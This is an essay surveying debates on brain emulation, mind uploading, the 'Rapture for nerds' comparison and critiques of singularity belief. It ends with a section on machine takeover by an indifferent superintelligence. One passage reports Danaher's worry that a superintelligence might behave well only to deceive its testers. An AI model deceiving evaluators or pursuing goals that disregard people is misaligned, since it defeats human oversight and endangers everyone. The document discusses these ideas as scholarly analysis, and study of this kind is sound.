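The biologist PZ Myers denied in August 2010 that the genome contains the brain's design, in an attack that Gizmodo republished as *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*. He argued that the genome contains molecular tools, and that the brain takes shape as cells interact during development. He wrote in a rejoinder that this process keeps adding information to the original seed. The neurologist Steven Novella (2010) reviewed the exchange in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*. He expected scientists to build an artificial brain eventually, but would not guess when. Myers's argument is an objection to deriving a brain from its genome, but not to scanning an adult brain, because a scan records what development has already produced.

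Two years later, Myers (2012) turned to scanning in *and everyone gets a robot pony*. He had worked with zebrafish brains a few hundred microns long and reported that even these were hard to preserve in a lifelike state. The best freezing method kept tissue in excellent condition to a depth of about 5 microns, but by 20 microns ice crystals had disrupted it. A scan of a human brain would therefore record a dying organ. In his view, the scan would also need to record the concentration of ions in every compartment, the molecules in transit along each fibre and the chemical state of every nucleus, and no method captures all of these. At the time, nobody could model a nematode worm, which has 959 cells.

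Chris Hallquist, the blogger Myers was answering, replied in the LessWrong discussion *PZ Myers on the Infeasibility of Whole Brain Emulation* that Myers had missed the roadmap's pages on levels of detail. Other commenters accused him of attacking a straw man, since hardly anyone proposed to simulate every molecule. Myers answered that people who copy a brain without understanding it cannot know which molecules to leave out. That is a fair worry, and Sandberg and Bostrom had listed it among their main uncertainties.

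One commenter replied that people sometimes recover after their hearts have stopped, even after a long time in extreme cold. If memories depended on the exact chemical state of each cell, these people should wake up without any. Memory is probably stored in something more durable, although this does not prove that it is visible under an electron microscope. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth (2012) argued that it is. He said a static map of all the connections would be enough if it included the sizes of synapses and the shapes of cells, so that researchers could match them with experiments on other brains.

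Preservation has improved since then. In *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article* (2015), Hayworth wrote that a new method, aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, could demonstrably keep a brain's connections intact for centuries. In 2018 its developers won a prize for preserving an entire pig brain. Myers's claim about deep tissue is therefore out of date, but his question about what to record is still a good one, because the method begins by flooding the brain with a fixative that alters its chemistry.

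Myers was wrong to ridicule the idea that an emulation could run faster than a living brain. He argued that the brain depends on precise timing, but a commenter on his post pointed out that the timing is part of the simulation, so a faster computer speeds up every part together. Myers then objected that the accelerated brain would need an accelerated world, which is true, but the roadmap already provided for a simulated one.

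### Consciousness and gradual replacement

Sandberg and Bostrom left questions about consciousness and personal identity to others. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed both at the end of *The Singularity* (2010), a long paper mainly about the intelligence explosion. That discussion later appeared separately as *Mind Uploading* (2014).

No instrument detects consciousness, so nobody could be certain that even a perfect simulation was conscious. Some philosophers hold that only living tissue can be conscious. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but the same is true of neurons.

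His main argument imagines tiny robots that replace a woman's neurons one at a time. Each replacement responds to every input exactly as the old neuron did, so she behaves as she always has and keeps saying that she is conscious. By the time she has no biological neurons left, her consciousness must have vanished suddenly, faded or survived.

Chalmers imagines a woman whose neurons are replaced one by one with computer components. If her consciousness vanished suddenly, a single neuron made the difference between full experience and none. If it faded, then at some stage she saw only in black and white while sincerely describing vivid colours, with nothing wrong with her reasoning. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that her consciousness most likely survived. A computer with the same organisation as her brain should then be conscious too. He concedes that a simulated rainstorm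 is not wet, but says that some properties do carry over to a simulation. A simulated computer is a computer, for example, and he thinks that consciousness also carries over.

The argument assumes that a device can duplicate everything a neuron does. Chalmers acknowledges that the thought experiment cannot be set up if neurons do something that no computer can calculate. A philosopher who thinks that consciousness needs living tissue can also accept that it fades. The woman's reports are no evidence against this, because the set-up guarantees them whatever happens to her experience. People can be wrong about their own experience, and some patients blinded by brain damage insist that they can see. But those patients usually have other impairments, while her judgement is intact, so the biological view requires a much stranger kind of error, which makes the view difficult, but not impossible,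 to defend.

### The copy and the replacement

A conscious upload might still be someone else. Chalmers tests this on two cases that point in opposite directions.

Suppose a machine scans Dave without harming him and activates the upload while he is alive. Chalmers calls the original BioDave and the upload DigiDave. It is natural to say that BioDave is still Dave, with his possessions and friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. If the scan had killed Dave, DigiDave would be exactly the same, and it is hard to see how Dave's death could turn a copy into Dave. If it cannot, the roadmap's procedure produces a digital copy of someone who has died.

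An optimist about uploading can answer that a person survives as whatever continues him most closely, so DigiDave, the upload, is Dave only if BioDave, the original, is gone. Dave's survival would then depend on what happened to somebody else, which seems wrong. Chalmers prefers a reply based on the philosopher Derek Parfit's work. On this view, uploading divides Dave, as if surgeons had put each half of his brain into a different body. He is not strictly identical with either successor, but he survives in both, and survival is what he has reason to care about. This leaves open which successor would own his property.

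In the other case, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with chips each month for a hundred months. Losing 1 per cent does not seem to end a person, and if Dave is the same man each month as he was the month before, he is the same man at the end. Critics can object that arguments of this form are unreliable. Taking one grain from a heap never seems to destroy it, yet eventually the heap is gone, and Dave too might survive a little less each month. Chalmers responds that the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains would then be gradually killing all of us. This response is weaker than it looks, because the body replaces living matter with more living matter, and someone who thinks a person is an organism will say that chips are different.

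Chalmers then imagines the replacement taking hours, then seconds, and sees no point at which speed should matter. At the limit, all the neurons are replaced at once, which is much like destroying the brain and starting a copy. If Dave survives the slow version, he should survive this one. But anyone certain that copying a dead brain does not save its owner can reason in reverse and conclude that gradual replacement does not save him either. To avoid both conclusions, a philosopher has to hold that the intermediate stages themselves keep Dave in existence.

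Chalmers is reasonably confident that he would survive gradual replacement, but he would hesitate before undergoing a destructive scan. However, engineers have done far more work on destructive scanning, which involves slicing the brain, than on gradual replacement. Gradual replacement requires robots that can imitate neurons, and nobody knows how to build them.

Philosophers have not become more optimistic about surviving uploading. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, cited by Chalmers, 38 per cent leaned towards survival and 31 per cent towards death in the related case of a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds a duplicate from new matter. A 2020 follow-up asked about uploading itself, and about 54 per cent chose death and 27 per cent survival. Transhumanists also disagreed with one another. The New Atlantis reported that the transhumanist philosopher Patrick Hopkins thought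 uploading would not preserve identity and that hopes for it treat the mind as the equivalent of a soul. Hayworth dismissed such doubts in *Killed by bad philosophy*, where he imagined people a century later asking why their grandparents had turned down the chance to live.

### Charles Stross's three arguments

In his June 2011 essay *Three arguments against the singularity*, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross summarized his view as "Santa Claus doesn't exist." He was responding to readers of his novel *Accelerando* who kept emailing him, assuming that he believed in the singularity.

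Stross began by arguing that superintelligence would have to come by way of human-equivalent AI, which he thought hardly anyone wanted. Human intelligence evolved to keep a primate alive, but people buy machines to do work, and want them to take hints without needing sleep or having aims of their own. A conscious machine would also raise the question of whether switching it off is murder, so society might restrict the research. Stross preferred the novelist Karl Schroeder's idea of machines whose sense of self attaches to their users. Such a machine might harm its user by accident, but would be no more likely to do so deliberately than a person is to shoot themselves in the head.

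Stross did not think uploading was impossible. He expected fierce religious opposition, because a working upload would seem to refute the existence of an immortal soul, and he suspected that the body and its surroundings would be harder to reproduce than the mind. He also discussed Bostrom's simulation argument, which concerns the possibility that we already live in a computer simulation. He thought it offered no guidance on how to live, since nobody inside a simulation could disprove it. The argument also has no bearing on when AI will arrive.

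The economist Robin Hanson complained in a reply, *Stross on Singularity*, that the essay was more of a rant than an argument. He wrote that most thoughtful believers already agreed that designers would try to make AI helpful and that unmodified uploads would not stay competitive for long. Neither point settles when AI will come, how fast it will improve or whether uploads will come before it. Several readers doubted there would be a holy war, since religion had survived abortion and modern medicine. Another reader said he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a self-directed AI tomorrow if they could. This answers the essay's first argument better than Hanson did, because a few capable people could build such an AI even if most people did not want one.

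Stross predicted "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain", which describes the first popular chatbots quite well. But AI companies later built agents that pursue a goal for hours with little supervision. Much of the work customers wanted done required more initiative than Stross thought anyone would pay for.

### How uploading came to stand for the whole subject

Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) introduced Stross's essay by defining the singularity as a break with history caused by tying our intelligence and consciousness to machines. That definition excludes a singularity made entirely by machines. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, first published in 2014, the novelist Ramez Naam wrote that people assumed he believed in a singularity because he wrote about uploaded brains and taught at Singularity University. In *Dude you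 broke the future* (2018), Stross still put self-improving AI and uploading on the same transhumanist wish-list.

Uploading appealed to people's wish not to die, whereas a machine that designs better machines is remote from most people's lives. Kurzweil promoted the two ideas together, and believers pressed Stross to say how soon they could "upload into AI heaven", an afterlife without a god. Uploading also let writers turn a superintelligence into a character with a human past. In the 2014 film *Transcendence*, the superintelligence is the upload of a dying scientist.

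Good's argument requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. The machine does not have to copy anyone's brain, preserve anyone's identity, or be conscious.

When people treated the two ideas as one, objections to uploading seemed to count against AI risk. Myers addressed his post on brain scanning to "singularitarians" in general, although he also wrote that he expected great advances in AI. His points about ice crystals don't affect whether engineers can build an intelligent machine by other means. Stross made a related mistake. He argued that nobody wants conscious machines with wills of their own, and concluded that we risk disaster only if we have self-destructive impulses. But a machine with no experiences could do great damage pursuing a badly chosen goal. Stross conceded this when he allowed for accidents, and Good meant his proviso about control to address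 that problem. It is unknown how many ordinary readers drew the same conclusions.

Uploading is one possible route to superintelligence, because a human mind in software could run fast and copy itself. Objections to uploading rule out only this route. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that partial success at emulating a brain might also help people who were building AI. They warned that human emulation could arrive with little notice if computing power was already plentiful when the last obstacle was overcome.

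### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Human emulation remains hypothetical, as the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine* also says.

The overview, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, identifies experimental data as the main obstacle and notes that researchers have not recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain at the level of single neurons. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and money for scanning facilities were most likely to hold the field back. Their cautious trend implied that a billion dollars would buy 10¹⁸ calculations per second, enough for the simplest model in the table, around 2023. The American supercomputer Frontier reached that speed in 2022 and cost about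 $600 million, but nobody has a human brain emulation to run on it.

Wiring diagrams have advanced further. In 2024 a large collaboration published the connections of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the report, and his colleagues used that map to build a simulation with very simple neurons, which correctly predicted many of the cells involved in feeding. This gives some support to Hayworth's belief in static maps, although predicting a feeding circuit is a long way from recovering a memory. However, the report's summary, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, lists recording brain activity as a core requirement alongside wiring and modelling.

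By one estimate, a faithful emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a bee, might be possible within a decade for a few hundred million dollars. Mammals are much harder. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion to pay people to correct the tracing errors. A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away.

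Meanwhile, AI has advanced without brain emulation. The report's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), emphasizes that modern AI systems differ fundamentally from brains, although both are described in terms of neurons and networks. Some people concerned about AI risk now hope that emulation could help. A LessWrong memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, considers whether emulated people could supply trustworthy human thinking while others develop superintelligence. If the Allen Institute is right about the date, emulated people will probably come too late for that unless AI greatly speeds up the neuroscience first.

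## The comparison with religion: "the Rapture for nerds"

The joke that uploading is an afterlife for programmers is older than Kurzweil's 2005 book. In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), the character Ellen Ngwethu mocks people who have turned themselves into machine intelligences and calls the idea "the Rapture for nerds". MacLeod may not have invented the phrase. Charles Stross said in an online conversation with readers, Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb that MacLeod had picked it up elsewhere, though Stross couldn't remember where (*Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*, 2012).

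Other writers soon made the same joke. In 2008 Richard Dooling published the book *Rapture for the Geeks*, and the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* ran an essay titled "Waiting for the Rapture". In September 2012 Stross and Cory Doctorow published *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a comic novel set in the late twenty-first century. Its technophobic hero, Huw, has to serve on a jury that decides which new inventions to release.

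*The Rapture of the Nerds* is less harsh than its title. Doctorow told readers that the novel expressed "measured ambivalence", not contempt, and that parts of the singularity story excited him as much as they did its keenest promoters. Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater" and thought it would be kind of cool if everyone went to AI heaven tomorrow. In *The Technological Singularity*, a thesis on singularity fiction, Stephens (2015) argues that Stross, Doctorow and MacLeod all treated the singularity as a metaphor to examine rather than something bound to happen.

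Magazine writers were less ambivalent. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*, from about 2014, calls the singularity "nothing more, or less, than the rapture for nerds". In support, it cites the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that human-level AI was three to eight years away. It also cites Ramez Naam's point that engineers were only building better specialised systems, which was fair in 2014 but no longer is. By 2016 Eden was complaining that critics who talked of a "Rapture of the Nerds" were treating the debate as illegitimate, which he thought unusual in a scientific controversy.

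### What the Rapture is

Many American evangelical Christians expect the Rapture, when Jesus will suddenly take all true believers from the earth. In *The Singularity and the Rapture*, the theologian Cole-Turner (2012) explains it through Hal Lindsey's 1970 bestseller. Lindsey wrote that believers will meet Jesus in the air and receive new bodies that never age or feel pain. Everyone else will stay behind for seven years of tribulation. A ruler called the Antichrist will bring peace for a while, then declare himself God, and a world war will follow. Christ will return to rule over a thousand years of peace, and will finally take apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassemble them as a new heaven and earth. The *Left Behind* novels turned this story into thrillers and sold millions of copies.

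Lindsey also gave a rough date. In Matthew's gospel, Jesus says that "this generation" will not pass away before these things happen. Lindsey took him to mean the generation that saw the founding of Israel in 1948, and counted a generation as about forty years. Other evangelicals dislike this sort of calculation. The pastor Rick Warren, an even more popular author, said that speculating about when Christ will return is futile. The joke therefore compares the singularity with one strand of modern Christianity rather than with religion in general.

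### Three meanings of the joke

A person who makes the joke may mean that belief in the singularity has the form of a religious belief, that people hold it for religious motives such as fear of death, or that it is false or too silly to discuss. Part of the joke's appeal is that the teller doesn't have to say which. These claims need different kinds of evidence. Readers can check the form by comparing Lindsey with Kurzweil, but learning about motives requires studying the believers, and whether the belief is true depends on facts about computers and brains.

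The table compares Lindsey's Rapture with Kurzweil's singularity and with the fears of people who worried about AI risk.

| | Lindsey's Rapture | Kurzweil's singularity | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | By about 1988 | 2045 | Usually none |
| Who benefits | Believers in Christ | People who live long enough and can get the technology | Everyone or no one |
| Death | Believers get bodies that do not age | Becomes optional | May come to everyone at once |
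| Higher power | A good God | Machines that people build and merge with | A machine that may not care about people |
| What people should do | Believe | Speed up the technology and stay healthy | Make the machine safe before it is too powerful to correct |

Cole-Turner points out that Kurzweil and Lindsey both expected a transformed world within about a generation. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, remarked that people who predict a utopia always expect it before they die. Kurzweil's date of 2045 only just fits this pattern, since he would be 97. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala did not find the pattern when they examined a collection of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in 2012. Unlike Lindsey, who took his date from a Bible verse, Kurzweil based his on the price of computing, which anyone can measure.

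The parallel is weaker for the elect, the people chosen for salvation. In Lindsey's account, God takes people because they believe. Kurzweil's forecast doesn't make immortality depend on belief, so a sceptic could take the same treatment. Access would still be unfair, largely because of differences in money and age. However, Kurzweil's 200 pills a day look a little like a believer's preparations.

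The promise to end death is the closest parallel between the singularity and religion, and some enthusiasts made it deliberately. *Super technology and a possible renaissance of religion* (2012), a blog post, quotes the "cosmists", who expected science to achieve "most of the promises of religions" and to resurrect the dead by "copying them to the future". They would collect an enormous amount of data about the past, reconstruct a dead person from it, and run the result like software on a new machine. Kurzweil hoped to bring back his own father. Unlike resurrection by God as theologians understand it, this method is physical and would fail if too little information about the dead survived.

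Kurzweil's vision also includes something like a transcendent power. He expects intelligence to spread outward after the singularity until it saturates the universe, and Cole-Turner wonders whether people like him are inventing a god that comes into existence only at the end. The Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) argues that the human being has taken over God's role, including omniscience and omnipresence. But Lindsey's God is good by definition, whereas the engineers who build a superintelligence could get it wrong.

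The comparison largely fails for AI risk. People at the Singularity Institute thought that a superintelligence would be disastrous by default, and that it would go well only if someone first solved a hard technical problem. "The Rapture" is a poor name for what they feared, because they wanted to prevent it and did not expect to escape if nobody solved the problem. Lindsey's readers, by contrast, were sure of how the story ended and that they would be saved. Some likeness remains, since religion also has prophets of doom, and people who think they may save the world can become self-important about it.

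### Robert Geraci and Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued that the resemblance is no accident. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses: alienation within the world, desire for a new, heavenly world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. His 2010 book of the same name added a fourth, a dualistic view of the world.

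Geraci found all of these in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his reading, these writers value the mind and see the body as a limit on it. Bodies learn slowly, forget quickly and die, and Moravec thought the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" was the worst thing about a person's death. Cyberspace replaces the heavenly kingdom, and the purified body becomes a program.

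Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, goes further, attributing these beliefs to the apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture. He writes that almost all the authors he discusses reject God but borrow the theme of salvation and the authority that comes with it. He contrasts this with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when some factories introduced robots. When Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton for the emperor's accession celebrations in 1928, some people prayed to it. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the buddha-nature. Geraci concludes that a culture can give robots a religious meaning without promising anyone an escape from the body.

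Geraci is convincing about the form of the belief, at least for Moravec and Kurzweil. Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote about the need for a new religion, which supports Geraci's argument. Doctorow, who interviewed Kurzweil for a science-fiction magazine, wrote in *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device* that he could not tell whether the singularity was a technical belief system or a spiritual one.

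The claim about origins is harder to establish. People everywhere want to avoid death and might arrive at similar hopes independently. A Buddhist scripture foretells a righteous kingdom without war where people live for 80,000 years, and it was not derived from the Book of Revelation. Geraci concedes that nobody could have predicted from studying ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds into robots.

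He also borrows the historian David Chidester's very broad definition of religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human with respect to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism easily fits this definition, but so does much moral philosophy and probably the novel *Frankenstein*.

Geraci's evidence that the ideas had spread is mixed. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one of the books, but he recruited respondents partly through a robotics website, and those who had read Kurzweil did not necessarily believe him. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci that they had never discussed these claims before. *IEEE Spectrum*, which went to more than 385,000 professionals, published a special report on the singularity in 2008, but most of the contributors thought it was far off or impossible.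 Singularity University is stronger evidence of interest, since more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

Geraci says the promises matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they affect how the public thinks about robots and what governments fund. He wants people to discuss them more, while people who say "Rapture for nerds" usually want less discussion.

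Some religious scholars think the comparison is too favorable to the singularity. According to Geraci and Robinson, the theologian Noreen Herzfeld noted as early as 2002 that although digital technology seems to offer some of what religions promise, its advocates' views conflicted with most of what Christians mean by transcendence. Rick Warren would presumably agree, since he tells his readers that the wish to become a god is Satan's oldest temptation.

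### Religious motives and biased forecasts

James Hughes, the transhumanist who thought Kurzweil had hijacked the word "singularity", saw the likeness to religion as a source of error. Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, starts from research showing that personality and culture affect which technological risks people fear, and adds that threats to the whole species bring out deeper biases. Millennialism, the expectation of a coming perfect age or final catastrophe, occurs in many cultures. Hughes argues that its secular forms lead people to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks, and to become fatalistic or otherwise respond badly. He does not dismiss the risks, and thinks that people who know about these biases can separate them from sober estimates.

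This is more useful than the joke because it suggests what to look for. Someone who believes in Kurzweil's curve may neglect a danger because they expect progress to take care of it, and someone certain of doom may neglect a precaution because they think nothing can help. Sceptics can also err by underestimating the risk because it reminds them of a street preacher.

Hughes (2012), in *The politics of transhumanism and the techno‐millennial imagination, 1626–2030*, also says that apocalyptic Christians had begun to include human enhancement in their End Times scenarios. He worried that violence between different kinds of believers was becoming more likely, since every side thought the fate of humanity was at stake.

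The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, whom Eden lists among those who see the singularity as a religious idea, drew on terror management theory to discuss the hope of living on as software. The theory holds that because people know they will die, they cling to beliefs that promise some kind of immortality. It offers a plausible motive for wanting to be uploaded, although a large replication project later failed to reproduce one of its best-known effects. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen replied that no special psychology was needed, because belief in an afterlife is so common that even a staunch atheist may look for a scientific version of it.

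Proudfoot also objected that believers in digital resurrection assume future minds will have human kindness. The physicist Frank Tipler, for instance, expected an ultimate intelligence to give us immortality because it loves us. The Singularity Institute, which critics saw as part of the "religion", made much the same objection to optimists about AI.

Fear of death explains much less about people who expected AI to kill everyone, who may have had other motives, such as wanting to do something important. But Proudfoot admitted that even a correct account of believers' motives would not falsify the singularity hypothesis, just as it would not falsify supernatural religion.

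### Bringsjord's charge of blind faith

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, examine believers' evidence rather than their motives. They distinguish three ways of coming to believe in something momentous and unseen. A rationalist needs a proof or a good deductive argument, an empiricist needs to perceive the thing directly, and a fideist believes without evidence or even against it. They say that no argument for the singularity succeeds, and that observation counts against it, since a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to use language. They conclude that believers are fideists and have no place in science.

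The categories leave little room for forecasting. Nobody can directly perceive an event that has not happened, and few predictions about the real world follow from a proof. An astronomer could perhaps deduce an eclipse from the laws of motion, but an economist who expects a recession has only trends, models and past cases, and we would not call her forecast blind faith. Bringsjord and Bringsjord do allow for weaker versions of rationalism and empiricism. The more of this ordinary evidence those versions allow, the harder it is to say that believers in the singularity have none.

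In the full version, which they wrote with Paul Bello for the 2012 volume *Singularity Hypotheses*, they attacked Chalmers's premise that human-level AI will eventually come. They argued that if human minds can do computations that no ordinary computer can, a machine built on ordinary computation would never match us, so the premise is not certain. Michael Anissimov, who worked for the Singularity Institute, replied that decades of cognitive science gave no reason to suppose that human minds can do this. The paper was right that the premise was uncertain, but belief in it is not therefore fideism, since people can think something likely without being certain of it.

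Vinge's reply was more relaxed. He agreed that pure rationalism, which he thought had little use outside mathematics, could not establish the singularity. When the future was uncertain, he preferred to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of which one was happening. He didn't mind a little fideism, since without it entrepreneurs would fail less often but would also miss or delay some wonderful inventions.

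The toddler was a good example in 2011, but machines can now converse far better than any toddler. If their failure to use language was evidence against the singularity, their success is evidence for it, or at least for the part about machine intelligence. The finished essay is less vulnerable to this objection because it concludes that believers are fideists whatever happens.

### Believers' replies

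Some believers took offence at the comparison. Singularity Utopia (2011) wrote *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?* in reply to the novelist William Gibson, who had talked of a "Geek Rapture". The writer argued that a cheetah and a car are both fast, but that does not make a car a cheetah. The writer added that a technological utopia might be heavenly without being heaven, just as a heart transplant saves a life without being a miracle.

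The argument is right that a few shared features do not make two things the same, but it does not address people's motives for believing in the singularity. Singularity Utopia also looks forward to immortality, travel to any planet and free products for all, and says that the singularity will "declare God is dead". These claims would not have reassured a reader who suspected that the belief was a substitute for religion.

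Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon and a transhumanist, did not regard the comparison as an insult. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011), he agrees with the writer Matthew Bailey that the singularity is not in itself a religion but is compatible with religious views. Bailey commented on the Bringsjords' abstract that a great many singularity beliefs, though not all, were fideistic, especially among people who "preach" the singularity. That seems about right, since people can accept Kurzweil's dates either because they are comforting or after checking the graph.

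In 2015 the philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, the institute that Hughes ran, observed that comparisons like "the rapture for nerds" seem intended to be pejorative, and then made a religious comparison of his own. Some theists say that we cannot count apparently pointless suffering as evidence against God, because God may have reasons beyond our understanding. Danaher saw a similar difficulty in the idea that a superintelligence might behave well only to deceive us. If good behaviour never counts as evidence of safety, it is hard to see what we could learn from tests. His comparison is useful because it identifies a particular step in an argument and the consequence of accepting it, though it doesn't show that a machine could not deceive anyone.

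### Does a religious form make the claim less likely?

A more careful sceptic can point out that people have predicted the end of the world many times and been wrong each time. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for Just Tech, sets fears of AI beside a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events. The list can serve as a reference class, a group of past cases with which to compare a new claim. If the singularity belongs in this class, it looks unlikely to happen.

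How much a claim's religious form should count against it depends on how much more often false claims take that form than true ones. To use made-up figures, suppose you give a dramatic claim about the future a 10 per cent chance of being true before considering its form. Suppose also that 50 per cent of true claims of this kind sound religious, compared with 80 per cent of false ones.

Take 1,000 such claims. A hundred are true, and 50 of those sound religious. Nine hundred are false, and 720 of those sound religious. So of the 770 religious-sounding claims, 50 are true:

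50 / (50 + 720) ≈ 6.5%

The resemblance has lowered the probability from 10 per cent to about 6.5 per cent, so it is evidence, but not very strong evidence. To lower the probability to 1 per cent, a religious form would have to be eleven times as common among false claims as among true ones. For example, if 80 per cent of false claims had that form, only about 7 per cent of true ones could.

That seems too low, because real events of great importance, such as a threat to everyone or the prospect of ending disease, also attract religious language. Lindsey thought that biblical prophecies of fire and brimstone referred to nuclear weapons. He was wrong about the timetable, but the weapons existed and could have killed hundreds of millions of people.

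The comparison also depends on which past predictions the sceptic counts. Every dated prediction of the end of the world has failed, but this is weaker evidence about extinction than it seems, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. Technologies that serious engineers thought possible include aeroplanes and Moon landings, which succeeded, and fusion power, which does not yet supply electricity. Past forecasts about AI are a closer match than either group. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, and one eventually did, but it took forty.

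Forecasters can abuse this excuse. Cole-Turner notes that when predicted events don't occur, believers tend to keep the broader faith and revise the details, as the first Christians did when the general resurrection didn't come. If people keep a forecast after every missed date, it can't be proved wrong. Kurzweil has at least kept to 2029 and 2045, so people will be able to tell if he was wrong.

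The record of failed prophecies and failed AI forecasts matters less as direct evidence accumulates. A doctor may begin with how common a disease is, but gives more weight to the patient's scan once it comes back. In 2011 there was little direct evidence, so it was reasonable to rely on the record. Today people can test what AI systems do. Those tests provide a good deal of evidence about whether machines might overtake us but very little about whether anyone will live forever, so a sceptic now has much better reason to rely on the old record when doubting immortality.

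Even the lower figure would not justify refusing to discuss the subject. If the claim in the example were that AI will cause a catastrophe, a probability of 6.5 per cent would be alarming, since people buy insurance against much less likely events.

### The TESCREAL critique

The comparison has since become part of a political argument. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a critique of what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for:

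- transhumanism
- Extropianism, an optimistic form of transhumanism that flourished in the 1990s
- singularitarianism, the belief that a singularity is coming and that people should help it to go well
- cosmism
- Rationalism, in the sense used on LessWrong
- effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good
- longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority

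*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) summarises and endorses Gebru and Torres's argument, which traces these movements to the eugenics of the early twentieth century, partly through their ideas about IQ. Gebru and Torres also say that the bundle, like Christianity, depends on a choice between utopia and apocalypse. A technology powerful enough to create paradise could also destroy humanity, and this danger encourages members of these movements to build it first rather than deterring them.

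This theory improves on "the Rapture for nerds" in one respect, because it includes the possibility of disaster. It treats what people hope for and what they fear as two possible outcomes of the same event, and it offers an explanation of why some people who warned about AI went on to found companies that build it.

The idea of a TESCREAL bundle is much less persuasive as an account of everyone who worries about AI. Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected in 2023 that it resembled a conspiracy theory and ignored left-wing traditions within transhumanism. The seven movements overlap, but their members disagree about a lot, including whether anyone should build superintelligence. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton as saying that digital intelligence is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but he reached that opinion after a career of building neural networks. A warning about AI could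 also be correct whatever the motive behind it, and even if it descended from eugenics.

Gebru and Torres make a better case that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Silva and Oduro tried to measure this in 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. They classified 2,182 as safety research, and only 8 of those mentioned race. This is partly because they put each paper in a single category and classed discrimination as ethics, so a paper mainly about racial bias would not have counted as safety. Another of their figures avoids this problem. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in the language of safety. These figures are evidence of researchers' priorities and vocabulary, but not of whether any of them have a religion.

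### The joke moves inside the industry

By 2026 the optimists' own language gave critics many grounds for the comparison with religion. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) notes the prophetic tone in which technology leaders announce a new era. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote a manifesto with the rhythm of a creed, in which "We believe in evolution" appears twice. *Digital intervention*, another essay on the same site, argues that critics of AI need the study of religion. They probably do need it to analyze a manifesto, since its author is trying to inspire people and chose the style himself.

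The comparison with religion is easier to overstate for pessimists. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* likens the fear of superintelligence to the story of Gog and Magog, enemies whose arrival leads to messianic redemption in Jewish thought. That story fits people who expect a golden age after a dangerous period, but not those who expect extinction, since nobody would be left to redeem.

The Free Press reported in 2026 that AI researchers at parties around San Francisco joke that they are "building God". The writer, who knows many of them, says that no one means it literally and that they are less religious than other Americans. The writer thinks that they find meaning in absorbing work, as people always have, and that this work happens to raise old questions about what we are and what comes after us. Outsiders often see the joke differently, as a sign that clever people who lost their faith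 are making a replacement. The writer's account is one observer's impression, but it is compatible with Singler's finding that avowedly atheist rationalist communities return to religious stories and images, because people can use religious language simply for lack of other words for something so large.

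## Machine takeover: hostile robots and indifferent superintelligence

Between 2012 and 2014, several well-known scientists and businessmen warned that advanced AI might destroy humanity, and newspapers often printed the warning beside a picture of a killer robot. The picture usually suggested a different disaster from the one in the warning. In a robot uprising, machines turn against people out of malice or a wish for freedom, which is how most people remember James Cameron's 1984 film *The Terminator*. The scientists were mostly worried about a capable system that harms people because its goal doesn't take them into account.

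Humans have often driven other animals toward extinction without meaning to. Eden gives the example of the sea mink, which hunters wiped out although nobody set out to exterminate it. In a University of Cambridge announcement in November 2012, the philosopher Huw Price compared our possible future to that of gorillas, which are dying out because people run their environment to suit human interests, not because people are hostile to them.

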